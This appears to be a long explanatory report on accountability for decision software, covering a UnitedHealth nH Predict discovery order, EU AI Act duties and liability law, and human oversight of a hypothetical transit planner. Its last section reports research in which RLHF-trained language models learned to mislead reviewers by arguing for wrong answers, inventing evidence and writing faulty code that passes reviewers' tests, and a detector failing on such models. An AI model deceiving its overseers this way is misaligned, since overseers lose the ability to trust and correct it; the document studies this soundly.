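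In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, a judge told UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that could show how the review worked. It includes:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- performance evaluations and pay records for staff who make recommendations about care
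- records from the company's AI Review Board, which oversees the tool, and the names of its members
- policies and training materials going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using the tool

The older records would allow a comparison of decisions before and after nH Predict. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove the software was responsible, since the company may have changed other procedures at the same time. The judge expressly left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

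The case was still at an early stage in the summer of 2026. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action on behalf of other patients. In August, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

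The judge did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she did not consider them relevant to whether the company broke its contract. The families may therefore learn whether staff followed the predictions but not whether the predictions were fair. The lengths of past patients' stays could reflect what insurers were willing to pay for as well as how long people needed care, much as past spending did in the hospital score. Checking this would require the kind of access that the hospital gave Obermeyer and colleagues.

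## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The American rule on decision tools makes hospitals responsible for software that someone else designed. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, spreads responsibility more widely. Legislators banned some uses of AI and listed others as high-risk. The company that develops a high-risk system must foresee the harm the system could do, the organisation that uses it must supervise it, and technical standards bodies write much of the detail. Most of these duties don't apply yet, because legislators postponed them in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

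### What a system is for

Suppose a company sells a camera system that monitors the machines on a packing line and reports faults, such as a slipping belt. A factory buys it and a year later starts using the recordings to rate its workers. The Act calls the seller the provider, meaning the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The factory is the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally.

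Much then depends on two definitions in Article 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July changes marked. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse needn't be malicious, and it includes a supervisor looking through the camera's recordings to see who took a long break.

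The provider therefore chooses the intended purpose through its sales materials and statements as well as its manual. If the provider promises managers in a brochure that they will see which workers cause the most stoppages, rating workers is part of the purpose. According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, expects providers to describe the purpose consistently in all their materials.

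To foresee misuse, a provider has to consider what customers want and how they behave. The provider's documentation therefore includes a model of people, but the camera software can still represent only belts and motors. Once the factory starts using it to rate workers, the software also has to represent what people do.

### The harms that legislators named

Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it doesn't define harm. In some cases the legislators made the judgment themselves. Article 5 bans, among other things:

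- manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons

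Unlike the ban on manipulation, the ban on reading emotions doesn't require anyone to show that harm happened or was likely, because the legislators had already decided that the practice was bad enough to forbid. If the factory's software inferred from workers' faces whether they were bored or resentful, no risk assessment could make it legal.

The Omnibus added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that a model can't tell whether the person in an intimate image consented. The legislators dealt with this by setting different rules for providers and deployers. Providers may not sell a system intended for making such images. They also may not sell one that foreseeably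 produces them without significant modification, unless it has adequate safeguards. A deployer, who is in a better position to know about consent, breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images.

Other uses are legal but high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products in Annex I, such as machinery, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably include many biological design tools.

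The camera isn't on the list in Annex III if its purpose is to reduce stoppages, though it might be a safety component if its purpose were to stop a machine before it injured someone. The list does include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so the camera would be on it if its purpose were to rate workers.

The European Commission has published examples of systems it would and wouldn't classify as high-risk. A courier company's software tracks parcels and tells the employee in charge when one leaves its expected route. This isn't high-risk, because the software supports workers and any monitoring of them is incidental. A scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and customer ratings and gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked is high-risk. The camera as sold resembles the parcel tracker, but the factory's later use of it resembles the scheduler.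 The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement doesn't affect classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, so the factory couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by having a manager make the final decision.

### Risks that somebody must judge acceptable

For everything on the high-risk list, legislators identified the kinds of harm that matter but not how much of each is too much. Under Article 9, in the European Commission's current edition, the provider has to manage risks for as long as the system exists, in four steps:

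1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the system is on the market.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks from step 1.

The last step doesn't mention misuse. Read literally, it would let a provider evaluate misuse and then do nothing about it. Other passages suggest that the legislators wanted more. Article 9 requires providers to design out risks found at any step of the process where that is technically feasible, and the rules on human oversight explicitly cover misuse. But providers need to consider only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and these methods can't easily remove a manager's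 wish to dismiss people.

Article 9 requires that the risk that remains after these measures "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but it doesn't say who judges. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the process. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

These choices can decide whose interests count. Suppose a system rates 400 workers and gives eight of them (2%) an undeservedly low score each month. Four of the eight are among the 20 workers who run the oldest machine, because their scores drop when the machine jams. The error rate is then 20% for those 20 workers and about 1% for the other 380. The system would meet a 2% limit on wrong scores overall but fail a 5% limit for the workers on any one machine. Article 9 sets neither limit. It requires providers to consider whether a system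 is likely to harm children and other vulnerable groups, but people who work on an old machine may not count as a vulnerable group.

Discrimination raises the same difficulty. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, which leaves important value judgments to AI developers and users.

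### The overseer and the deployer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a rating system could attach the relevant recording to every low score and tell employers to have a supervisor watch it before giving anyone a warning. Even the measures that the deployer carries out therefore depend on what the provider thinks might go wrong.

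The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether awareness is enough, and whether the law should instead regulate the risk of over-reliance itself. Their doubt seems justified, because doctors' review at the American hospital corrected little of the score's error. They also argue that automation bias has causes in a system's design and in the workplace, which a duty placed mainly on providers doesn't fully address. For example, a supervisor who has to check 60 scores in a morning may approve them all despite knowing about automation bias.

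Under a stricter rule for face recognition, nobody may act on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule might not apply to arrests like that of Robert Williams in Detroit.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint overseers with enough training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If following the instructions may still put people at risk, the deployer must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The article also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face recognition search of recorded images. Detroit's settlement has a similar but stricter rule.

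The Act's duty to follow instructions would have changed the dispute over Amazon's Rekognition, in which police were free to ignore the recommended threshold. A vendor could include such a threshold in its instructions for use, and a police force that ignored it could then be breaking the law. But the vendor writes the instructions, so it could make them less demanding to attract more customers.

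Workers have a weaker position. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but not to get their agreement. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, people can afterwards demand a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Article 2 allows member states and collective agreements to protect workers further. For example, a union could negotiate a limit on wrong scores for each machine, which would give the people being rated a say that the rest of the Act doesn't give them.

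### Which deployers have to assess people's rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on people in more detail before they start using it. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect in their setting, the specific harms it could do to them, and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

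The assessment required by Article 27 comes closer than the provider's general analysis to addressing who will bear the harm. But the duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance, so an ordinary factory doesn't have to do one. Article 27 also doesn't require deployers to consult the affected groups they identify.

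*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that national authorities may examine effects on rights more rigorously. It contrasts this with the provider's duties, which are the same across the EU so that companies can sell their systems in every member state.

### The factory becomes a provider

When the factory decides to rate its workers with the camera, it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Article 25 then treats the factory as the system's provider, with all the duties of a high-risk provider, and the original seller stops being the provider of that specific system. The table shows what each party has to foresee or do once the postponed duties apply.

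| When | Who | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Seller | No Article 9 analysis, because detecting faults isn't high-risk |
| Before the ratings start | Factory, as provider | Identify the risks of rating workers, consider how managers might misuse the scores, test the system and judge what risk is acceptable |
| Before the ratings start | Factory, as deployer | Inform the workers and their representatives, and appoint trained overseers |
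| While the ratings are in use | Factory, in both roles | Monitor the system, keep logs, correct problems and stop if people are at risk |
| After a decision that harms a worker | Factory, as deployer | Explain the system's role if the worker asks |

The seller had no duty under Article 9 to foresee that a factory might rate its workers, however obvious this was, because the article applies only to systems that are already high-risk. The rule on foreseeable misuse therefore gives people the least protection from tools that are harmless as sold but easy to use harmfully. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because making every seller of industrial cameras study employment law would be expensive, and the factory knows its own plans. The factory might consider, for example, that workers will skip breaks to protect their scores, or that a manager will use scores meant for training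 to choose whom to dismiss.

But the factory probably doesn't know how the software works. To help, the Omnibus spelled out what an original provider owes a new one, including technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. It also kept an exception under which a seller doesn't have to cooperate or hand over the documents if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

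Such a sentence is easy to add, so most sellers have a reason to include it. The factory would then have to meet a provider's duties without the information it needs, and might have to buy a system designed for rating workers or give up the idea. The exception could discourage casual changes of purpose if authorities enforce the rules, but otherwise the disclaimer protects the seller without helping the workers.

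It is also unclear when misuse becomes a change of purpose. A supervisor who checks one recording is probably misusing the camera, while a factory that adopts monthly ratings has clearly given it a new purpose. Many cases will fall in between. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the Commission's AI Office is still developing guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

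### Whether standards bodies decide questions of value

Providers want to know what "acceptable" means before they sell a system, and technical standards are supposed to set out how to comply. At the Commission's request, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), once such a standard has official status, companies that follow it may presume that their systems meet the Act's requirements.

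Critics object that this gives a technical committee power over questions of value. Nobody elects its members, and taking part requires time and expertise that companies can provide more easily than unions or patients' groups. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists complex relations between stakeholders, high costs and the setting of thresholds as challenges for these standards. A committee that set an acceptable rate of wrong scores would be deciding how many workers an employer may treat unfairly, even if it considered the number an engineering question.

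Officially, the values come from the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. This is convincing for record-keeping, where the Act states the requirements and engineers can work out how to meet them, but less so for acceptable risk, because the Act doesn't set a level of acceptable risk for the committee to translate.

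The standards bodies also defend their process as open. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that all national members and stakeholders can comment on a draft during its enquiry stage. It also announces that a draft with a positive result at that stage can skip the final vote, and that any comments will then have to wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, but it means a definition of acceptable risk could take effect before anyone had dealt with a union's objection to it.

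The best reply to the critics is in the draft standard on risk management. According to *AI Risk Management*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any acceptable levels. The committee's draft therefore leaves the provider to decide how much harm is too much. Both limits in the example of the 400 workers look objective enough to qualify, and a provider could choose the one its system passes. The critics are right that elected legislators didn't make this judgment, but a company is more likely to make it than a committee.

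By late 2026 only some of the standards were ready. The quality-management standard, which covers how a provider organises its work, applies as an official standard from 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The risk-management standard went out for comment as a draft in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*), and a record-keeping standard was also still a draft that year.

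### The new dates

The delay in the standards helped to cause the delay in the law. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules should start only when standards and other guidance were available. CERRE reports that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they may have to comply before the standard on risk is finished. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review (2026) describes how it moved the high-risk duties, which had been due to begin in August 2026 for the Annex III list:

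- From 2 December 2027, they apply to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including those that rate workers.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices.

Until December 2027, the factory can start rating its workers without an Article 9 analysis. Data protection law and the ban on inferring emotions still apply.

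### Judging software after it has caused harm

The AI Act mostly requires people to predict harm, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets courts judge software after harm has happened. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software used over the internet among the products the directive covers.

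According to the European Parliament's summary of the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented and labelled the product. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless.

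If the camera fails to detect a loose guard on a machine and the machine crushes a worker's hand, the worker could sue the seller. The seller might reply that it sold the camera to find slipping belts, and the court would have to decide what safety people could expect from a product presented that way. The judge would then be choosing the default that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern left open in their definition of harm, with an injured person in the courtroom and evidence of what went wrong. The judge may also find the failure easier to foresee than the seller did, because it has already happened.

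Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) adds that the Directive includes duties to disclose evidence, allows courts to presume a defect in some circumstances, and extends liability to software updates. The disclosure duties could matter a great deal, because outsiders would struggle to show that software was defective without seeing how it works.

Under the Directive, a product can be defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires, so a provider's neglect of its duties under Article 9 of the AI Act might be used against it in court. But for almost a year, courts will be able to hear claims under the Directive before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, and will have to rely more on the safety people were entitled to expect.

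The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover unfairness as such. The worker with the crushed hand could claim compensation under it, but a colleague who lost his job because the software blamed him for an old machine's jams would normally have to rely on employment or discrimination law.

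## A transit plan checked by people

Police, hospitals and employers all rely at some point on a person to accept or reject a system's output. If the designers kept models of humans out of the system, these checks could reintroduce one. They usually will if anyone uses the verdicts to change the system, but how much information gets in, and how much damage it can do, vary greatly between arrangements.

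Kumar and Garrabrant consider a system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers have tried to make it safe but aren't certain they succeeded. They run it on data about an invented city, then on stranger ones to see how it performs in unfamiliar conditions. Each time, it produces a sensible-looking network and supports it with arguments and figures. The developers must decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

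Kumar and Garrabrant had an advanced general AI in mind. A narrow program that turns a street map, a budget and a list of journeys into transit lines and timetables raises the same problem. Nobody can ride the network before it is built, so reviewers have to judge the plan by how it looks on paper.

### Why approval can be good evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the plan more if the system had produced it without modelling people. A system that models people aims partly at good transport and partly at their approval. Where these conflict, the developers should worry that the plan favours approval, because they test the results with human judgment and have no separate measure of what people really want.

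They compare this to an exam. A student who studies the subject gets a mark that reflects what she knows, but if she studies only past papers, a high mark increasingly reflects her skill at passing exams. The human model corresponds to the past papers, and the audit to the exam.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 plans are good and that reviewers approve 18 of those. If the system has no information about the reviewers, they might also approve 8 of the 80 bad plans, so 18 of the 26 approved plans (69%) are good. If the system has learned what persuades them, they might approve 48 of the bad plans while being just as careful, so only 18 of the 66 approved plans (27%) are good.

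The developers need what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit, in which the system's output shares as little information as possible with the judgment that tests it. A reader of their essay illustrated the value of independence with three safety measures that each work 60% of the time. At least one works in about 94% of accidents (1 − 0.4³) if they fail independently, but in only 60% if they always fail together. A city that appoints two more panels of reviewers therefore gains little if the same attractive map misleads all three panels.

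Public transport is a fairly easy case. Another reader pointed out that travel time and reliability capture much of a network's quality without relying on opinion, so developers can compare these measures with the reviewers' impressions. The reader doubted that anyone could describe human values in general so concisely. Even for a transit plan, someone has to decide whether saving commuters five minutes justifies a longer walk for people who find walking difficult.

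Human judgment can return to the planning program in four main ways:

| How judgment returns | Where the human model sits | Pressure towards plans that only look good |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself concerns people | In forecasts of what passengers will do | Weak, because the forecasts are about travel |
| Developers repair the program after a rejection | Spread among the rules and settings they change | Moderate, and it builds up over many repairs |
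| Developers train the program on verdicts | In the trained program and any model of the verdicts used to train it | Strong, because training rewards approval directly |
| A separate filter learns to imitate reviewers | In the filter | Weak if it checks finished plans once, strong if the program searches for plans that pass |

### Passengers in the task

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it seems difficult to specify a transit system without modelling the people who will use it. The planning program could take a fixed table of journeys, such as 4,000 people going from the northern suburbs to the hospital each morning, and treat the passengers like parcels. But the city is new, so forecasting software has to predict those journeys, and that software then contains the model of people. The forecast may also become wrong when the plan changes, because a good train line leads people to take different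 jobs, move house or sell their cars. To allow for this, the planning program has to predict people's choices itself.

Such predictions are still crude. *The Unreasonable Difficulty of Modelling Reasonable People*, a transport modeller's essay, treats transport modelling as a branch of modelling human behaviour. It places the field roughly where language modelling was forty years ago, when the models were tidy and easy to interpret but handled language badly.

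The planning program does better when it predicts passengers more accurately, so there is constant pressure to model them. This is mostly pressure to be right about passengers. Knowing how many people will walk ten minutes to a station reveals little about which diagrams impress a reviewer, so the audit can stay fairly independent. Because reviewers are passengers too, a program that learns how much people dislike changing trains also learns something about its reviewers. That does little harm, since the inconvenience is a real fault in a plan.

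A reader of the essay made a similar point about a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model represents human behaviour, but it would be strange to abandon it for being too close to a system that plans the perfect crime. The example is a fair reply to anyone who treats all models of humans as equally dangerous, because a narrow program can forecast people's behaviour without having any means of influencing them.

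Human models can also develop unintentionally. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to be much more likely in a system trained on text and video made by people than in one trained in a computer-generated virtual world. David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has suggested a stricter rule under which developers would use only training data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI. A transit planner could hardly follow this rule, since data on streets, office hours and school terms describes human life.

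Strict rules against modelling people could also backfire. One critic of the essay warned that if designers reduce the total amount of human modelling, what remains may be mostly implicit and hard to understand. An openly labelled forecast of passengers may therefore be safer than a ban on representing them, because outsiders can find the forecast and check it.

### Repairs after a rejection

When reviewers reject a plan, the developers look for the cause and change the program. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that this process favours plans that fool the reviewers, even if no version of the program models people. Kumar and Garrabrant call the process outer-loop optimisation, because the selection happens between versions of the program and not within the search each version runs.

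For example, reviewers might reject a plan because one line makes an odd detour. The detour may be a mistake, or it may serve a valley that a straight line would miss. If the developers add a rule against detours, the next plan passes, but the program now has a rule about geometry that encodes some of the reviewers' taste.

A reviewer's yes or no, without comments, carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Twenty rounds carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million equally likely descriptions of the reviewers' taste. If reviewers approve 90% of plans, each verdict is easier to predict and carries only about 0.47 bits on average, so 20 rounds carry about 9. A ten-word comment could carry much more, up to about 100 bits if each word is chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000.

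These limits apply to the verdicts, not to the developers, who already know a good deal about people. After one rejection, a developer may guess that the committee dislikes untidy maps and rewrite the whole drawing routine. That repair can put much more information about people into the program than the one bit the verdict carried.

Rohin Shah doubted that a system can be useful without information about human preferences. He expects the most useful systems to be those that get the most bits of this information and interpret them correctly. By that reasoning, developers who allow only 20 bits of feedback must put nearly everything else the city wants into the specification themselves.

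Even a few bits can mislead if plans differ more in their appeal than in their quality. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer's score for a plan is the sum of its true quality and its surface appeal, which vary independently and follow normal distributions. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and surface appeal has a standard deviation of s. The reviewer picks the highest-scoring plan out of 100, which conveys less than 7 bits. Then:

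expected true quality of the chosen plan ≈ 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

The figure of 2.51 is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √(1 + s²), and quality contributes a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of that.

| s | Expected score | True quality | Surface appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
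| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Raising s from 0.5 to 2 makes the winning plan look twice as good to the reviewer but halves its actual quality. The winning plan is still better than the average plan, whose quality is zero, so in this example even a superficial reviewer is better than none. The outcome could be worse if making a plan more appealing lowered its quality, for instance if money for a suburban line went into a spectacular central station.

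A program without a model of its reviewers can't deliberately search for what appeals to them, so s should stay fairly small. This is one reason to agree with Kumar and Garrabrant that selection between versions is the lesser danger. The other is that this selection happens less often. Developers might repair a program 20 times, while a program with a built-in model of approval can apply it to each of a million drafts.

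Developers can also limit the effect by keeping some reviewers away from the repairs and asking them to judge only the final plan. A reader of the essay proposed a similar test for software. Developers would derive many plausible models of people's preferences from the same past verdicts, choose a plan that satisfies half the models, and test it on the other half. This would catch a plan that passes only because of quirks in a few models, but not one that passes because of a mistake shared by all the verdicts.

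### Verdicts as training data

The pressure is much stronger if developers train the system on the verdicts. They often do this with language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People evaluate a model's answers, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their evaluations, and developers train the language model to score highly with it. The model of the human evaluators is at first in the reward model, but the language model can then learn what earns approval.

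*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what this does to reviewers' judgment. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and reviewers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and reviewers with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Both tasks had an independent standard of correctness, so the researchers could check whether the work reviewers approved was correct.

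They used two reward models for the questions, one trained on evaluations of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots' responses. For programming, they used a simple rule that imitated reviewers. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
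|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, imitation of reviewers | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The reviewers were no less careful than before, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540.

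The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose much less than after training on approval. On the questions, reviewers more often said they were unsure, because the model had not been trained to make its explanations persuasive. The comparison suggests that the reward for approval caused most of the deception, which makes it the best evidence here for Kumar and Garrabrant's argument.

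The results don't transfer directly to a transit planner. Language models learn a lot about people from the text they train on, while a planner that handles only maps and timetables could learn about its reviewers only from their verdicts. It couldn't invent a statistic, but it might learn that people prefer symmetrical maps. A planning committee would also have months to examine a plan, which should help it find more mistakes.

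But training can supply many more verdicts than a series of repairs can. The reward model for general preferences learned from 38,716 comparisons, each between two answers. If each comparison carried at most one bit, together they could carry up to nearly 2,000 times as much information as 20 yes-or-no verdicts.

### A filter that imitates reviewers

Reviewers are slow and expensive, so a city might train a separate program to predict their verdicts and reject bad plans automatically. This filter is a human model because it represents what people approve of. The planning program remains unchanged, and its designers could still truthfully say that it contains no human model.

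The filter mainly saves time if it checks each finished plan once and nobody uses its verdicts to change the planner. But if the planner can submit any number of drafts and keep the one with the highest score, the two programs together search for plans that will be approved, much like a single program trained on verdicts. In the earlier illustration, suppose the filter scores plans exactly as the reviewer would and s is 2. Choosing from 10,000 plans instead of 100 then raises expected surface appeal by 2.40 but expected quality by only 0.60, from 1.12 to 1.72.

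A filter can also be a human model even if it mentions no person or opinion. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues observed that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward matched reviewers' verdicts almost as well as reviewers matched one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63). Actual correctness matched the verdicts less well, at 0.49.

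Training against this rule also affected real reviewers. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass all the tests that a reviewer wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but was easier to recognise as wrong.

A transit filter could represent reviewers in the same way. A rule that no journey may need more than two changes looks like an engineering constraint, but it also represents reviewers' habits if the developers chose it because reviewers always check the number of changes. A planner that exploits the rule may then produce slow routes with few changes. Software that compares a biological design with known pathogens represents organisms instead, though it would begin to represent reviewers if its developers retrained it on reviewers' decisions.

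### Feedback on results and on reasoning

In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah at first expected that how much a system learns about people would depend on its task, regardless of where its feedback came from. Garrabrant replied that people do more than mark answers in the leading proposals for overseeing advanced AI. In iterated amplification, a system learns from people who break a hard problem into easier parts. In debate, people judge arguments between AI systems. Garrabrant thought this kind of oversight would teach a system a lot about people, even if its task had nothing to do with them.

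Shah said he hadn't appreciated this before, and it led him to distinguish between feedback on results and feedback on process. For the transit planner, a result could be the average journey time in a simulation, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Feedback on process would concern the program's reasoning, such as a complaint that it should never have considered closing the station beside the hospital. Nobody has a correct way to grade reasoning independently of people, so the grades contain information about the people who give them.

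How much feedback on process adds to a system's information about people depends on the task. Shah guessed that it might multiply that information by ten in a physics system, a figure he admitted making up, but add only about 1% in sales or marketing, where the system already needs so much. A transit planning system falls somewhere in between, since it needs information about passengers but not about the people who check its reasoning.

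Developers who grade only results give up the oversight of reasoning that Shah wanted to keep, and this is a serious loss even for a narrow program. A transit-planning program graded on simulated journey times might exploit a fault in the simulation that lets two trains use the same track at once. A reviewer could notice this by following the program's reasoning, but might think the plan was good if they saw only the journey times.

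Garrabrant accepted that a system left to discover its own way of reasoning may reason in ways people find alien. He considered this a different risk from manipulation and wasn't sure which was worse, so he wanted researchers to work on both. Shah agreed that a system without human models might be safer if it were only somewhat more capable than people, but argued that a vastly more capable system with its own goals could seek resources, learn about the people around it and turn against them. That argument carries little weight for a program that only draws train lines.

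Developers can also inspect a system's reasoning without using what they find as feedback. They could stop the planner whenever it seemed to be reasoning about its reviewers. Garrabrant mentioned a method for checking credit-scoring software, in which a second program is used to predict applicants' race from the scorer's internal activity. If the predictions are accurate, the scorer contains information about race. He imagined a similar check for whether a system is thinking about people, though it would have to work much better.

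Wen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for faulty programs by examining a language model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on one that had learned to satisfy simulated reviewers. This is only one method, but the result gives some support to Garrabrant's doubts about overseeing a system that has learned about its overseers. Developers who retrain the planner after every alarm may also select for versions that the detector misses.

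### Reviewers who are themselves unreliable

An independent audit depends on the auditors' judgment. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, worries that this judgment may fail even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason why human values should be more robust. People may judge sensibly only within a small range of situations whose limits are hard to define. Even an AI that is trying to help could push people outside that range by changing their lives faster than their moral thinking can develop. It could also search so extensively for things people like that it finds some that appeal to them for bad reasons.

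A reviewer who has always lived among cars may be a poor judge of a city without them. She can still misjudge it when the planning system has no information about her tastes, although withholding that information prevents the system from exploiting her mistakes.

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and should often notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Dai answered that explicit reasoning also goes wrong, and that some false arguments are extremely persuasive. He accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both may be wrong in the same direction. For a transit plan, Shah's argument seems largely right, since reviewers know they have never seen the new city and can ask for evidence from similar ones. The argument is less reassuring about changes that nobody has experienced.

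Dai suggested an AI that ultimately answers to idealised people, for example simulated people living in a safe and familiar environment, and treats the opinions of real people as evidence of what the idealised ones would decide. Shah replied that he would often trust people who are in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. A resident who pushes a wheelchair up the hill to the station every day knows something that a simulated reviewer might not. Dai's remedy would also need a very detailed human model, because the system would have to predict what people would want under conditions that none of them has experienced. Designers who wanted to keep human models out of the system would have to accept the reviewers' ordinary mistakes.

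A city can catch some of those mistakes by opening one line before it approves the rest and comparing actual journeys with what the planner and the reviewers predicted. This gives the developers feedback on real results, but it takes years, and the passenger counts won't include people who can't reach the station.
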